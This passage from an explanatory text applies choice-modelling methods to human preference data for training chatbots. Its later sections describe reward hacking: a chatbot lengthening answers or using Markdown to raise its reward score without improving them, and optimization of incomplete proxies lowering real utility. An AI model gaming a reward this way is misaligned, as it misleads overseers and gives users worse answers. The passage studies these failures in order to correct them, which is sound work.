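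In short surveys, the mistake can be impossible to detect. Suppose half the raters have a part-worth of 0.3 for warmth, the other half have 2.0, nobody ignores it, and each rater judges two pairs that differ only in warmth. About 55 percent of raters will pick the warm answer twice, 35 percent once and 10 percent never. A model in which 31 percent of raters ignore warmth and the rest have a part-worth of 1.59 predicts the same percentages. With more choices per rater, an analyst could eventually distinguish the two explanations, but only by fitting a model that allows for both.

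Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) tested this objection on three surveys of travellers in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*. In one survey, 368 British rail and bus commuters each made ten choices among three trips, and a standard zero-weight model estimated that 44 percent ignored the fare. When Hess and colleagues let the model estimate both fare part-worths instead of fixing one at zero, the weaker was −0.85 per pound and the stronger was −11.68. The weaker part-worth is clearly different from zero, so the roughly half of commuters in that class do react to fares, though about one-fourteenth as strongly as the others.

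This model has the opposite weakness, since a class with a small part-worth may include some people who really ignore the attribute. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend a combined model, which keeps the zero-weight class but lets everyone else's part-worths vary continuously, as in mixed logit. The table compares the standard and combined models' estimates of the share of people who ignored an attribute.

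| Survey | Attribute | Standard zero-weight model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| | Average delay | 81% | 48% |
| 996 rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| | Wifi | 94% | 80% |
| 915 respondents to an airline's survey | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The rates fell most for attributes that nearly everybody has a reason to care about and stayed high for extras like wifi, as we would expect if the combined model is closer to the truth. But the results depend on the shape the analyst chooses for the continuous part. Hess and colleagues used a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, so it leaves little for a zero-weight class to explain. *When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2022) addresses the same problem in marketing.

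Arora and colleagues applied both the standard zero-weight model and the combined model, which also lets tastes vary, to the choices of 404 health workers in Ethiopia, half of them community health workers. Each worker made seven choices between two jobs with six attributes, and could also choose to stay in their current job. In the standard model, all of the community health workers ignored salary, 83 percent ignored workload and 70 percent ignored the quality of the facility. In the combined model, 68 percent ignored workload and none ignored any other attribute. Arora and colleagues count Lagarde's study among those that modeled non-attendance without letting tastes vary, so its figure of under 3 percent in Ghana is probably too low.

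Even the combined model can give odd results in small samples. It implied that all 40 administrators and other non-clinical staff ignored whether a job would improve people's health. BIC also favored a plain mixed logit, with no zero-weight classes, for the half of the sample made up of these staff and mid-level clinicians. Once a model lets tastes vary, there may be little evidence left that people ignored any attribute.

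### Comparing what people say with what they do

Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013), in *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, compared the two methods. They had 571 Norwegian doctors each make 12 choices between two medicines for a patient with a chronic condition, then asked the doctors which attributes they had ignored.

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Inferred, equal tastes | Inferred, varying tastes |
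|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 23% | 37% | 8% |
| Effectiveness | 9% | 22% | 8% |
| Cost to the patient | 25% | under 1% | 0% |
| Patient's preference | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| Doctor's own experience | 26% | 27% | 3% |

The doctors' statements and choices differ most on the cost to the patient. A quarter said they ignored it, but their choices show almost no sign of that. Hole and colleagues suggest that these doctors wanted to signal that this cost wasn't their main concern. *Evaluating producer preferences and information processing strategies for drought risk management tools*, a study of 2,306 Bangladeshi rice farmers, cites earlier work in which stated and inferred non-attendance also had little in common.

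What people say they ignored is still a useful clue. Hole and colleagues let the probability of ignoring an attribute depend on the doctor's own statement, and the model fitted much better. When the model also let tastes vary, the estimated probability of ignoring total cost was 50 percent for doctors who said they ignored it and 3 percent for the rest. For the patient's preference, the figures were 79 and 13 percent. Doctors' claims to have considered total cost were therefore much more reliable than their claims to have ignored it.

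### Watching where people look

Eye tracking doesn't depend on people's memory or on a model of their choices. *The Effect of Thinking Time on Attribute Non-Attendance in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Mandeville, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) used it to study 25 choices between two kinds of primary care appointment. The study compared people who could go at their own pace with people who had to wait for a minimum "thinking time" before moving on. Skipping attributes saves no time when people have to wait anyway, so the comparison helps to distinguish people who skip attributes because they are in a hurry from people who skip them because they don't care about them.

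Kelvin Balcombe, Iain Fraser and Eugene McSorley reported in 2015 that most of their respondents looked at most attributes most of the time, and that only a minority consistently skipped any. The attributes people said they had ignored also differed substantially from the ones they hadn't looked at. Neither result shows which attributes people used in their decisions, because someone can read a price and then disregard it. Eye tracking gives better evidence of non-attendance than of attendance, since an attribute that a person never looked at can't have affected the choice, unless the person guessed its value from the other attributes.

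### What happens to willingness to pay

Willingness to pay for an attribute is its part-worth divided by the part-worth of cost, so it is zero for someone who ignores the attribute. If someone ignores cost, the denominator is zero, and the ratio taken literally implies that they would pay any amount for any attribute they value.

Analysts often avoid the infinite values by leaving out the people who ignored cost, but this can make the estimates worse. In the first survey of Hess and colleagues, the standard logit implied that commuters would pay £2.16 to save an hour of travel. The zero-weight model implied only £0.46, because the calculation counted people who "ignored" travel time as willing to pay nothing but left out those who "ignored" the fare. The combined model gave £6.09, and a mixed logit without any zero-weight class gave £6.00. Since the mixed logit gives nearly the same estimate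 without infinite values, Hess and colleagues suggest that analysts may do better to leave out the zero-weight class and let tastes vary.

The results also depend on why people ignored the attribute. In the earlier example, a shorter walk to campus (0.6) was worth $150 a month in rent (−0.4 per $100). Now suppose these part-worths hold for students who use both attributes, while 50 percent of students ignore the walk and 20 percent ignore rent. If they do so only to save effort, they have the same preferences as the others and the walk is still worth $150. If they do so because they don't care, Heidenreich and colleagues multiply each part-worth by the share of people who used the attribute:

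$$\text{WTP} = \frac{(1-0.5)\times 0.6}{(1-0.2)\times 0.4}\times \$100 \approx \$94$$

To find out which reading was right in their own study, they compared 330 managers in Britain's National Health Service who had used an advisory service for problems with doctors' performance to 113 who hadn't. The managers chose between packages of support that the service might offer. Knowing the service should make the choices easier, so if people ignore attributes to save effort, experienced managers should ignore fewer of them. But only 5 percent of the experienced managers considered every attribute, compared with 17 percent of the others, and 37 percent ignored the advice attribute, compared with 12 percent of the others. In discussion groups before the survey, some managers had complained that the service's advice was bureaucratic or unhelpful.

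Heidenreich and colleagues conclude that the difference reflects preferences. If they had treated non-attendance as a way to save effort, the estimated value of the packages would have been 18 percent higher on average. The comparison is clever, but its premise is questionable because experience can also teach people shortcuts. The model also didn't let tastes vary within each group, so some managers who seemed to ignore advice may have cared about it a little.

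When there is no evidence about why people ignored an attribute, analysts can report the figures for both explanations. In *Response patterns in health state valuation using endogenous attribute attendance*, Hole, Norman and Viney (2015) recommend this for the weights health economists use to compare quality of life in different states of health. Their weights matched those of standard models if non-attendance reflected preferences, but not if people were simplifying the task.

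The correction doesn't always change the estimates much. Hole and colleagues estimated how much extra public spending the Norwegian doctors would accept for a medicine that worked for 90 percent of patients instead of 60. The estimate was 46,000 kroner a year with the standard logit and 52,000 with a model that allowed for varying tastes and non-attendance. For a medicine the patient preferred, the estimate rose from 36,000 to 56,000. They suspect the changes were mostly modest because doctors choose between medicines every day and rarely need shortcuts.

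### Raters who stop reading

A conjoint survey displays its attributes in a table, but a rater has to find the attributes of an AI answer by reading it, so stopping early is a form of non-attendance. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except where the reader pointed the mouse, so the mouse's path showed roughly what they read.

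Readers rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer, but skipped more and more towards the end. Answers averaged about 130 to 140 words, and readers skipped on average about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognize the worse answer early and don't finish it. Moving a mouse over blurred text is slower than normal reading, so people may skip different amounts in ordinary rating work.

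Suppose that 60 percent of raters read far enough to notice a factual error in the last paragraph, and that correctness is worth 2.0 to all of them. The correct answer then wins 73 percent of the time instead of 88, which gives an estimated part-worth of 0.99. If every rater notices errors in the first paragraph, those errors still have a part-worth of 2.0. A reward model trained on these choices takes in the whole text, so it could learn that late errors are about half as bad as early ones, though no rater believes that.

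Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they read the whole answer. Pairs of raters who agreed had looked at 58 percent of the words, and pairs who disagreed had looked at 57 percent. If all the raters skip the last paragraph, they can agree perfectly and all miss an error there. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers.

Written reasons are a cheaper source of evidence. HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's 2025 successor to HelpSteer2, includes raters' written justifications for their preferences. A rater who writes that one answer contains a wrong date has evidently considered accuracy. But a rater may also check both answers, find no errors, and not mention accuracy at all. Counting how often justifications name an attribute therefore measures how often it decided a choice, or seemed to, and gives at best a lower bound on how often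 raters paid attention to it.

### Inattentive users and unusual ones

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, who have no obligation to read either answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless ones. They take the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is usually better. If $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that A wins among attentive users, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks A with probability

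$$P(\text{A}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

A user with $\eta = 1$ chooses like an attentive person, and a user with $\eta = 0$ chooses at random. Among the eight patterns above, the random user is the one who ignores every attribute.

Choices alone don't identify both a user's attentiveness and $\mu$. As Cai and Li point out, a user who picks A 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with $\mu = 1$. They propose having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate $\mu$ separately. With 40 labels, an estimate of 0.7 has a wide 95 percent interval, from 0.56 to 0.84. If $\mu$ is the same for everyone, an error in it scales every user's estimated attentiveness by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

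Estimating one user's attentiveness takes many choices. If $\mu$ is 0.7 and a user picks A in 54 of 100 comparisons, the estimate of $\eta$ is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.25. Cai and Li report that filtering out inattentive users improved training, but a careful user who prefers model B's plainer style will pick A about half the time or less, and the formula treats this as carelessness. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when $\mu$ differs between them, but their argument concerns users who ask about different things. Users who ask the same questions but want different answers are harder to tell from careless ones, and a filter based on this model would remove some of them.

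### Labels that express no preference

A rater may also read everything carefully and still have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in the data used to train chatbots. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, in which people often gave unrelated answers when asked about the same political issue months apart. Psychologists and political scientists call such responses non-attitudes.

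In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply to a question about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

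These figures cover only cases selected for being inconsistent, so they don't imply that more than half of all labels are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two categories mainly by whether the content gives people any basis for a preference, so we would expect inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges to count as non-attitudes, and all of them did. A person whose use of the scale drifts may still firmly prefer one of two answers.

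They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is. The same person's scores for similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 36 percent of cases. That overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers judged one request to be more harmful in more than half of these comparisons. For requests they considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time.

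Inattention could explain some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and content of the requests. They also found that less consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. This doesn't show that filtering makes the verdicts more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

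### Overlooking, not knowing and not caring

Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers that differ only in correctness and picks the correct one half the time. The rater may have overlooked the errors, read them but been unable to recognize them as errors, or not cared about them. The estimated part-worth of correctness is zero in all three cases, but that estimate is right only if the rater doesn't care about correctness.

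Researchers could distinguish between these raters with two follow-ups. In one, they ask the rater to check both answers for accuracy and choose again. In the other, they tell the rater which answer is wrong.

| Reason for the original choice | Choice changes after a request to check | Choice changes after being told |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the error | Yes | Yes |
| Couldn't recognize the error | No | Yes |
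| Doesn't care about errors | No | No |

Conjoint researchers already use reminders in a similar way. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* compares inferred non-attendance before and after a reminder in a study of livestock markets. Raters can guess from either question which answer the researcher wants, so some who don't care about an attribute will switch anyway.

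If raters overlooked the error, a reward model should learn the weight of correctness from raters who noticed such errors, and the builder should change the task so that more raters notice them, for instance by using shorter answers or asking a separate question about accuracy. If raters don't care about such errors, a weight of zero accurately records their preference. The builder may still want the chatbot to be correct, but has to justify that on grounds other than these raters' choices.

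Asking raters to concentrate harder doesn't help if they can't recognize errors. They need help from experts or fact-checking tools. Leaving their labels uncorrected can do more damage than a missing weight. People who can't judge accuracy directly tend to look for signs of it, and a long, confident answer may seem more likely to be right. Their choices then give length a positive part-worth, although they would prefer the shorter answer if they knew both were correct. Arora and colleagues may have run into a simpler version of this problem. Their respondents seemed to prefer a salary 20 percent below average to an average one, and the researchers suspect that people read "20%" as 20 percent more. These respondents had noticed salary and may well have cared about it, but they misread the amount.

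## Checking for attributes that were left out

Length can get a positive part-worth even when raters spot every error. This happens if longer answers are correct more often and the analyst has no variable for correctness. Raters choose the longer answers because they are correct, but the analysis attributes those choices to length.

### Missing from the model

Suppose raters value correctness at 2.0 and brevity at 0.5, but the analyst recorded only length. In 60 percent of the pairs that match a long answer with a brief one, only the long answer is correct. In the other 40 percent, the two are equally correct. The long answer has 1.5 more utility in the first group of pairs and wins 82 percent of them. In the other group it has 0.5 less and wins 38 percent. Overall, long answers win

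$$0.6 \times 0.82 + 0.4 \times 0.38 = 0.64$$

of the time. The log-odds of 64 percent is 0.58, so the analyst gives brevity a part-worth of −0.58, although every rater values it at +0.5. More comparisons would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. When two recorded attributes always move together, the software at least can't settle on an estimate, but here nothing in the output looks wrong.

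One way to check is to have experts verify the correctness of the answers in a random sample of pairs. Out of 200 pairs, about 80 would have two equally correct answers, and long answers would win 38 percent of those, which gives the right part-worth of 0.5 for brevity. The 95 percent interval would be wide, from about 0.05 to 0.95, but it would rule out −0.58.

An omitted attribute can also bias the estimates when it is unrelated to the recorded ones. In a linear regression the other estimates are still right on average, but in a logit model they shrink toward zero. Suppose each pair has a warm answer and a plain one, and only the warm answer is correct in half of the pairs and only the plain one in the other half. The warm answer wins 95 percent of the time when it is correct and 27 percent when it is not, or 61 percent overall. If correctness is left out of the model, the estimated part-worth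 of warmth is 0.45 instead of the true 1.0.

Unrecorded differences in correctness shrink the part-worths much as hurried rating does. The same calculation for brevity gives 0.21 instead of 0.5, so warmth still counts about twice as much as brevity. But raters whose pairs often differ in correctness will seem to care less about warmth than raters whose pairs rarely do.

### Missing from the display

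Recording correctness doesn't solve the problem if the raters couldn't see it. People often guess a missing attribute from the ones in front of them, such as a product's quality from its price. The marketing researchers Joel Huber and John McCann showed in 1982 that these guesses affect how people evaluate products. If a survey shows prices but not quality, the estimated part-worth of price combines people's dislike of paying with the value they place on the quality they infer from it.

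Suppose raters can't check facts and believe that 70 percent of long answers and 30 percent of short ones are correct. This belief adds 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 to the utility they expect from a long answer, while its length subtracts 0.5, so they pick the long answer 57 percent of the time. Adding the true correctness of each answer to the model would not help, because the raters never responded to it.

In 2018 the political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey used the term "information equivalence" for the condition that such studies violate, which is that changing one attribute doesn't change what people believe about the others. Randomization alone can't guarantee this. Even if a computer assigns length at random, raters may still assume that long answers are more accurate. The usual precaution is to state the other attributes.

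Stating them changes the question, however. Many American cities leave candidates' parties off the ballot in mayoral elections, so an experiment that shows the party doesn't measure how race affects votes in those elections. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, separated the direct effect of an attribute from the effect of what people infer from it. They divided about 4,500 people at random into three groups:

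- One group chose between candidates whose party was visible.
- Another saw candidates without a party and guessed it.
- The third chose between candidates without seeing a party.

People took 70 percent of Black candidates to be Democrats, but only 30 percent of white candidates. To find the inferred effect of race, Aklin and colleagues in essence compare two sets of white candidates, one with the mix of parties that people guess for Black candidates and one with the mix they guess for white candidates. They estimate how much this difference matters from the choices of the group that saw parties.

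Race affected choices mostly through respondents' guesses about a candidate's party. Respondents assumed nonwhite candidates were Democrats, which helped those candidates among Democratic respondents and hurt them among Republican ones. The direct effects of race were much smaller. The effect of political experience was almost entirely direct, even though showing the party changed the estimate. Researchers therefore can't measure inferences just by comparing results with and without the missing attribute, because the difference also includes any interaction between that attribute and the one being studied.

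The method assumes that reading a candidate's party has the same effect as guessing it. It also assumes that people who link race with party would otherwise vote the same way as people who don't make that link but have the same recorded characteristics. The third group allows a partial test. Among Democratic respondents, the method predicted less support for white candidates and more for Black candidates than the third group showed, so the direction of the race effects is more certain than their size.

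Researchers could use the same design for AI answers. One group of raters would see fact-check results, another would guess which answers were correct, and a third would compare the answers as usual.

### Instruments for unobserved quality

Economists who work with sales records can't control what buyers see. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, studied 2,217 car models sold in the United States over twenty years. They knew each car's price, size, fuel economy and power relative to weight, and whether air conditioning came as standard, but buyers also respond to things like styling. They therefore added a term $\xi_j$ for the quality of car $j$ that buyers can see and the analyst can't. In the logit version of their model,

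$$\ln s_j - \ln s_0 = \beta \cdot x_j - \alpha p_j + \xi_j$$

where $s_j$ is the car's market share, $s_0$ is the share of consumers who buy none of the cars, $x_j$ lists the recorded attributes and $p_j$ is the price.

This has the form of an ordinary regression with $\xi_j$ as the error term, but better-styled cars also cost more, so fitting it that way would understate how much high prices put buyers off. An instrument, a variable that affects the price but is unrelated to the unobserved quality, can correct this. Berry and colleagues built their instruments from the recorded attributes of the cars on the market. For example, a car with many close rivals has to be cheaper, however stylish it is. The estimate then relies only on the differences in price that the instruments predict.

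| | Without instruments | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on price | −0.089 | −0.216 |
| Coefficient on air conditioning | −0.035 | 1.289 |
| Models with inelastic demand | 1,494 | 22 |

Demand for a car is inelastic if a 1 percent price rise reduces its sales by less than 1 percent. The company could then make more money by raising the price, so it is hard to believe that demand was inelastic for two-thirds of all models. The uncorrected regression also implied that air conditioning made cars slightly less attractive, so that coefficient had the wrong sign, as the one for brevity did.

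The correction depends on the assumption that recorded attributes are unrelated to unobserved quality, which Berry and colleagues call strong. It would fail if a manufacturer put its best engines in its best-looking cars. The method also needs accurate market shares, which come from many purchases of each product. In preference data for AI, each answer usually appears in only a few comparisons, too few to give a reliable share for calculating its unobserved quality.

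### Control functions

Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, describe a method that works with individual choices. It has two steps:

1. Predict each product's price from its recorded attributes and the instruments, and keep the residual, the part of the price that the prediction misses.
2. Estimate the choice model with the residual as an extra variable.

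A product priced higher than its recorded attributes predict probably has some unrecorded quality that buyers value. Including the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted price, in the model helps account for that quality, so the coefficient on price no longer absorbs its effect.

Petrin and Train applied this to 11,810 households choosing between an antenna, two kinds of cable package and a satellite dish. Without the correction, three of the five income groups seemed to like higher prices. With it, all five disliked them, and the price coefficient for the poorest group went from −0.02 to −0.10. The method of Berry and colleagues gave −0.09 on the same data. This agreement supports the calculations but not the instruments, because both methods depend on them. Petrin and Train used the prices that the same cable company charged in other cities, because these reflect the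 company's costs. If the company advertised nationally, demand and prices could rise together everywhere, and the instrument would fail.

For AI answers, length takes the place of price. An instrument would have to change an answer's length without affecting anything else that raters care about. A randomly assigned instruction, such as a target of 100 or 300 words, is the obvious candidate. The first step would predict each answer's length from the prompt and the instruction. An answer that is much longer than predicted may contain something useful that the analyst didn't record. The second step would add the difference between the two answers' residuals (actual length minus predicted length) to the choice model.

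But a chatbot told to be brief may also leave out a caveat, or skip a step in which it would have caught an error. The instruction would then affect correctness as well as length, so it couldn't serve as an instrument. Checking a sample of answers written under each instruction would reveal the more obvious failures. *Addressing Endogeneity in Discrete Choice Models* (2010) compares control functions with another approach, which treats the omitted quality as a hidden variable and measures it through indicators. For AI answers, the indicators could be experts' ratings or automated fact-checks, though both are imperfect.

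### Length and formatting in reward models

A reward model reads the whole answer, so its input contains every attribute of the text, but it may be unable to recognize some of them. For example, a small network that can't check a proof can easily detect its length. If longer proofs were correct more often in the training data, the network will learn to reward length instead of correctness.

One remedy is to declare the suspect attribute. *BA-DPO*, short for bias-adjusted direct preference optimization, adds a term for each rater's bias towards it:

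$$P_k(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2 + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers, $\delta$ is 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is the bias of rater $k$. The chatbot learns only from the rewards, so whatever the bias term absorbs doesn't influence it.

The raters' choices can't determine how much the bias term should absorb. *BA-DPO* proves that the differences between raters' biases can be worked out from the choices if the raters judged enough of the same pairs, but that the average bias can't be. If long answers have an advantage of 0.58, a reward of 0.58 for length with no bias fits the choices perfectly, as does a reward of zero with a bias of 0.58, or a reward of −0.5 with a bias of 1.08. By default, the method leaves the chatbot's tendency to write long answers roughly where it was before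 preference training. The builder can set another target, but has to justify it on grounds other than the choices.

The main test with real raters used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, raters chose the longer one 73 percent of the time. The table shows the results for a small chatbot with half a billion parameters. The gap in the last column is the accuracy in predicting raters' choices between answers of different length, minus the accuracy for answers of similar length.

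| | Average length in tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 0.13 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 341 | 0.02 |
| R-DPO, an earlier length penalty | 311 | −0.04 |

BA-DPO removed just under half of the added length, and about the same share in an eight-billion-parameter chatbot. It's hard to say whether that is the right amount. A gap near zero suggests the chatbot no longer relies on length, but an unbiased model could have a gap too, because answers of different lengths may differ more in quality and so be easier to compare.

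The estimated bias was about 0.8 in the small chatbot and 0.7 in the larger one, compared with a raw advantage of 0.99 for long answers. The rest was attributed to other features of the text. The larger chatbot may be better at recognizing the qualities that go with length, though the two were also trained differently.

Correcting one attribute can shift the problem to another. At its originally published strength, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share of answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, from 58 to 70 percent. Raters in MultiPref liked Markdown about as much as length. BA-DPO can handle several attributes at once, but the builder has to think of each one, and a program has to be able to detect it in the text. In a test with artificial raters biased towards two kinds of names in the signature, declaring only one kind left the bias towards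 the other in place.

### Separating features without declaring them

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid the need for a list of attributes. Its method, CausalRM, splits the network's embedding of an answer into two parts, one meant for features that cause people's preferences and the other for everything else. Only the "causal" part feeds into the reward. A second, small network is trained to predict raters' choices from the other part, while the embedding is trained to make those predictions fail. A third network is trained to reconstruct the original embedding from both parts, which prevents the method from discarding information.

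To test CausalRM, they planted a false clue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. In the test data they added it to both kinds equally often. The phrase lowered the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by 11.4 percentage points and that of CausalRM by only 1.7. Without the phrase, CausalRM was also slightly more accurate, at 72.3 percent compared with 70.6 on dialogue. Chatbots trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 percent of math problems, compared with 67.8 percent for the ordinary reward model and 72.5 percent for the best rival.

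These results are encouraging, but the method's design doesn't fully explain them. A phrase that predicts raters' choices helps the reward, so training tends to push it into the "causal" part, and the second network pushes it out of the other part. Only a penalty on how much information the "causal" part holds works against this. The penalty may favor a few strong signals over many weak ones, but a strong signal can also be spurious. We can't tell from choices alone which features caused them, as the brevity example illustrates, and splitting the embedding adds no evidence.

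Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average score barely changes with answer length, while the other models' scores vary a lot. This is weaker evidence because the answers come from different math problems, and the training loss doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Lengthening an answer without changing its content would be a better test.

### Forecasting choices and optimizing scores

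Whether an omitted attribute matters depends on what the model is used for. The analyst who gave brevity a part-worth of −0.58 can still forecast that long answers will win 64 percent of the time. The forecast will be right as long as the mix of answers stays the same, because it includes the advantage that long answers get from being correct more often. The model also works for choosing between existing answers. The long answer in a pair has on average 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 more utility than the brief one, so a chatbot that always picks the long one does better than one that picks at random.

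Training a chatbot on the score produces new answers, whereas forecasting a market doesn't change the products. The chatbot can add words without correcting anything, and each time it turns a brief answer into a long one, the score rises by 0.58 while the rater's utility falls by 0.5.

Training also magnifies the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward $r$ as a mix of what people really accept and a spurious feature. RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original chatbot. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a reward advantage of 0.58 for long answers multiplies their odds by 18, so a chatbot that wrote long answers half the time before training writes them 95 percent of the time afterward. In a forecast, the same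 0.58 moves a share from 50 to 64 percent.

This makes the problem hard to notice at first. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores reflect real quality early in training but come to reflect superficial features once the answers no longer resemble those people judged. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small legal-reasoning example in which training on surface features of good answers strengthened those features but lowered accuracy on 84 test cases. Its analysis also shows that if such a reward has no penalty for abstaining, the best strategy is never to commit to an answer.

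### A theorem on incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting attributes makes optimization harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine maximizes a proxy that contains only some of them. All attributes compete for limited resources. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement.

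Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement and a lot of the other two:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together, because an extra unit of revenue reduces diversity only slightly. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility because the loss of diversity outweighs the added revenue, and utility ends up below its starting level.

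The theorem generalizes this. Among the feasible states that give the person at least some chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the machine can still raise the proxy value by taking a little from an omitted attribute to increase an included one. The new state must therefore have utility below the chosen level. If this works for every level, full optimization pushes the person's utility below any given level.

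The result needs several assumptions. Beyond some point, every change in the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which holds if each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it takes. The proxy must stay fixed while the machine maximizes it. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Correctness in the running example has a limited range, because an answer can't be worse than wrong. A chatbot that starts with correct, long, plain answers and optimizes only brevity and warmth could end with wrong, brief, warm ones, which lowers utility from 2.0 to 1.5. An omitted attribute such as the safety of medical advice can fall much further.

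Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that relaxing the assumptions helps. If the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy can rise only when utility does. The penalty for departing from the original chatbot is a crude version of this, since it limits change in general without protecting any particular attribute. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to contain the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Updating a reward model this way would mean collecting new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers and looking for attributes that have become worse.

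*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument beyond omitted attributes to any fixed objective that judges outcomes, including one learned from human choices. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that maximizes such an objective causes a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behavior is harmless under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the system's competence. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount gives good results.

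By their measure of information, a choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so all 30,847 judgments in MultiPref amount to less than four kilobytes. A reward model also draws on what its underlying language model learned from human writing, but nobody knows how much of that helps it tell good outcomes from bad ones. The conditions also require the system to know its environment and maximize the objective exactly, which current chatbots don't do.

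*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of possible rewards that are all sufficiently correlated with the true one. If the set includes some rewards that favor length and others that penalize it, padding an answer is no longer a safe way to score well. But the builder has to assume how strong the correlation is, because measuring it would require the true reward.

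## Extracting shared factors from many people's choices

When many people judge the same options, a statistical model can infer a latent basis, or set of shared factors, from the patterns in their agreements and disagreements. This doesn't require a list of attributes, so the model isn't limited to those its builder thought of. Psychologists and marketing researchers built such models decades ago, and several methods for personalizing chatbots now apply the same idea to reward models.

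### From a table to a few dimensions

The analysis starts from a table with one row per person and one column per option. Suppose four raters score four answers. The analyst subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores so that generous and strict raters become comparable.

| | Correct, warm | Correct, plain | Wrong, warm | Wrong, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
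| Rater 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rater 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The analysis uses only the 16 numbers, not the column headings. A common technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the pattern across the columns that comes closest to reproducing the whole table when each rater can have a different multiple of it. Here the pattern is (½, ½, −½, −½), and the multiple is 2 for every rater. SVD then repeats the search on what is left over and finds the pattern (½, −½, ½, −½), with multiples of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

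Together the two patterns reproduce the table exactly. For example, Rater 2's score for the correct, warm answer is 2 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 1.5. From the headings, we can identify the patterns as correctness, which all four raters value equally, and warmth, about which they disagree. Correctness accounts for 62 percent of the sum of squared scores and warmth for 38 percent. An analyst who kept only the correctness pattern would conclude that all four raters want the same thing.

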